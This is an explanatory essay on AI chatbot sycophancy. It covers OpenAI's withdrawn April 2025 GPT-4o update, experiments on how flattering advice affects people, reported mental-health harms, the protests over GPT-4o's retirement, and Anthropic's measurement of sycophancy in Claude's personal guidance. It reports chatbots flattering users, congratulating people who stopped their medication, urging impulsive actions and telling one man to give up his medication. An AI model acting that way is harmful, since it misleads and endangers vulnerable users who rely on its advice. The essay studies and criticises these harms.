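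These are large improvements, and the A/B figures matter most because they come from real conversations. The fixed test is less convincing because OpenAI had trained the model to lower its sycophancy score. A low score therefore partly shows that the training worked, and any flattery the scoring misses would go unnoticed. OpenAI also didn't publish an absolute rate of sycophancy in real use, so a lot could remain even after a 69% fall. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It could not have made that check in April, but it didn't publish the numbers.

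The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

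## Chatbot personality and the danger of advice that pleases

A chatbot's flattery can harm people even when they enjoy it. In a message to Goldman, who published it on 1 May 2025, Willison compared the problem to having "a digital yes-man available 24/7". He warned that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice that was "really just meant ...".

Willison gave no evidence for this warning, and a short comment to a journalist hardly needs any. The warning depends on the assumptions that people ask chatbots for personal advice, that chatbots tend to give answers that please them, that people mistake praise for judgement, and that they then act on the advice. Researchers have since looked at each assumption, and they know least about the last.

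### From asking for advice to acting on it

OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a priority. Willison (2025) closed his post of 2 May with this passage, which he took as an acknowledgement of "how much more responsibility these systems need to take on". That responsibility belongs to OpenAI, because the company decides how to train the model and when to release it. Asking AI for personal advice is also common outside ChatGPT. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

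Cheng and colleagues also measured how readily chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One of the models was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the tendency is older than the April update. The update seems to have made it worse. OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering people, the new model had been "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", which matter more to someone seeking advice than praise for a school paper does.

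Some evidence suggests that people mistake agreement for judgement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called a flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as a critical one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a popular chatbot, whose default replies made them more confident but no closer to finding it. But blatant flattery can make people trust a chatbot less. VentureBeat (2025) quoted an X user whose sister found it hard to trust ChatGPT after the April update because it praised everything.

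*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. That is only partly reassuring, because a sycophantic model can supply plenty of reasons, as ChatGPT did for every compliment in its reply to the absurd business plan on Reddit.

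### Two experiments on the effects of flattering advice

In April 2025 a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT was telling a friend with relationship problems that every negative thought was correct and that they should break up. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar situation by having 800 people in the United States discuss a past conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. About half the participants got a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The others got one instructed to treat their actions as unjustified and unacceptable.

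On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points (about 25%) more in the right and 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In related experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and wrote to the other person. Half apologised or admitted fault after reading an approving answer, compared with 75% after a critical one.

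The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot. They compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from the critical one making people doubt themselves. They also asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. And they asked right after the chat what people intended to do, which may differ from what people later did.

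Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more encouraging result. They gave 1,500 people decision problems from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Each person said which way they were leaning and then made a final choice, either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from their leanings, narrowing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than having no chatbot did.

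This surprised experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further towards their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to the useful information that even a flattering chatbot gives people. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate.

Both findings can be right because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with none. Flattery can make advice worse and still leave people better off than no advice would. On that reading, Willison's warning is too broad for everyday decisions. But none of the 1,500 participants was deciding whether to leave a partner or stop a treatment, and an average over many tasks is weak evidence about rare cases of serious harm.

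The experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether people want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people like some validation but not too much, or like it more when discussing their own quarrels than when discussing investments.

### The reports about medication

Willison gave a more alarming example in his June 2025 talk, saying that ChatGPT "was also telling people they should get off their meds". This claim is probably based on two exchanges that circulated in late April, but ChatGPT didn't tell anyone to stop taking medication in either of them.

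One example came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI. The user says they have stopped taking their medication and left their family, who they claim were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied "good for you" and said it was proud of them. VentureBeat described the message as an example prompt, and it looks like a test rather than a real request for help. When an editor at The Verge entered the same text, ChatGPT gave a more measured reply.

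The other came from a Reddit user. According to CNN (2025), the user wrote that they had stopped their meds and begun a "spiritual awakening journey", and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." Gerken reported in the BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI would not comment on this case.

Both users told ChatGPT that they had already stopped. Congratulating someone on a dangerous decision is bad, since it may keep them from going back to their medication, but it is different from suggesting the decision. Willison's wording fits a later case better. On 13 June, The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had told Eugene Torres to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine, and that he had done so. Willison could not have meant that story, because his post *The last six months in LLMs, illustrated by pelicans on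 bicycles* (2025) shows that he had given his talk the week before.

### Mental health crises

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases are much more serious than a bad business plan, but they are only weak evidence about the April update in particular. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored a version that was also sycophantic, while the reporters describe people returning to ChatGPT for hours a day throughout the spring and summer.

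The word "during" is important. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had objected to the Times's earlier story about Torres, which opened by saying that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality. Gruber (2025) saw plenty of evidence that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but none that it had caused them. Torres himself had asked about living in a simulation, and Gruber thought Torres's medication suggested that he was not entirely well beforehand.

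Gruber is right that the story doesn't establish a cause, though his inference from the medication is weak. Torres and his mother said he had no history of illness that might cause a break with reality, and people take sleeping pills for many reasons. But the objection matters less for judging ChatGPT than Gruber implies. Even if Torres was already unwell, it was dangerous for ChatGPT to tell him to stop his medication and see less of his friends and family. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will talk to many people who are unwell.

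A count of known cases can't show how common such harm is. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from those who would have been ill anyway. In August 2025, Willison posted a TikTok user's joke on the subject, which asked why anyone would "invent a new form of insanity and then charge people for it".

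### When a chatbot should agree

A model that argued with every user would be no better. Caulfield makes this case in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, drawing on his experience building a tool that looks up film scenes. He once described a scene that was playing on his television, and the AI insisted that he had probably misremembered it. He also imagines a spreadsheet that blocks people from entering next year's expected income because they earned less last year. He argues that a rule requiring the AI to always correct the user can't work because the AI is not always right.

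Caulfield accepts that agreement can do great damage in the wrong situation, and that people often welcome correction about money and health. He would like software to adapt to the situation, and to stop making people think they are hearing someone's opinion.

His examples involve facts that the user is in a better position to know than the model. A model can accept such facts without endorsing the user's conclusions. It could have accepted that the Reddit user had stopped taking medication without saying it was proud of them. Relationship advice is harder because the facts are often in dispute. A model given only one partner's account has no good reason to reject it, but accepting every detail more or less means siding with that partner.

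### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into the opposite problem when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and experts who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries agreed it was safer. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time without warning, which upset many users.

In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) quoted a Reddit user who relied on the old model for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". He found this fascinating because he mostly used ChatGPT for research, code and drawings of pelicans. "Emotional nuance is not a characteristic I would know how to test!" he wrote. This admission shows the limits of his expertise, because judging whether a conversation is good for a lonely person takes different skills from the programming skills needed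 to compare two system prompts.

Willison also passed on a point that Casey Fiesler, a professor, made on TikTok about the change. OpenAI had recently said that ChatGPT should not answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. Fiesler agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful, but noted that people who already relied on it for such advice could be hurt by losing it suddenly, which is true even if the advice was poor. The protests don't show whether GPT-4o was good or bad for the people who missed it, since Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, and some users wanted GPT-4o for creative writing.

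Altman gave way within a day and promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and he said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before withdrawing it again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of later models. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% may still be a lot of people. TechRadar reported renewed anger, but this time OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the withdrawal and says developers can still use the model in their own software.

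### Sycophancy in conversations with Claude

Willison wrote little more about sycophancy. His long, wide-ranging review of the year, *2025*, does not discuss the GPT-4o incident. On 3 May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted new figures from Anthropic without comment, and in August that was still the latest post under his sycophancy tag.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic randomly sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used an automatic grader to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 38% of those about spirituality and 25%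 of those about relationships.

Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones, because Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude more often on this subject than on others, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. It used these patterns to create training examples for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, although Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new examples.

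The 9% is compatible with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because Cheng's team chose cases in which the user was in the wrong, while Anthropic counted every request for guidance, including many where there was probably nothing to flatter. The grader was also a Claude model, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small share of its judgements by hand. If it makes the same errors of judgement as the model it grades, the true rate could be higher. Its grades may also be less reliable for conversations about spirituality, where people disagree about what a frank answer would be.

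Anthropic can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards. It suggests interviewing users after they receive guidance, which would test Willison's warning about life decisions more directly than counting flattering replies.
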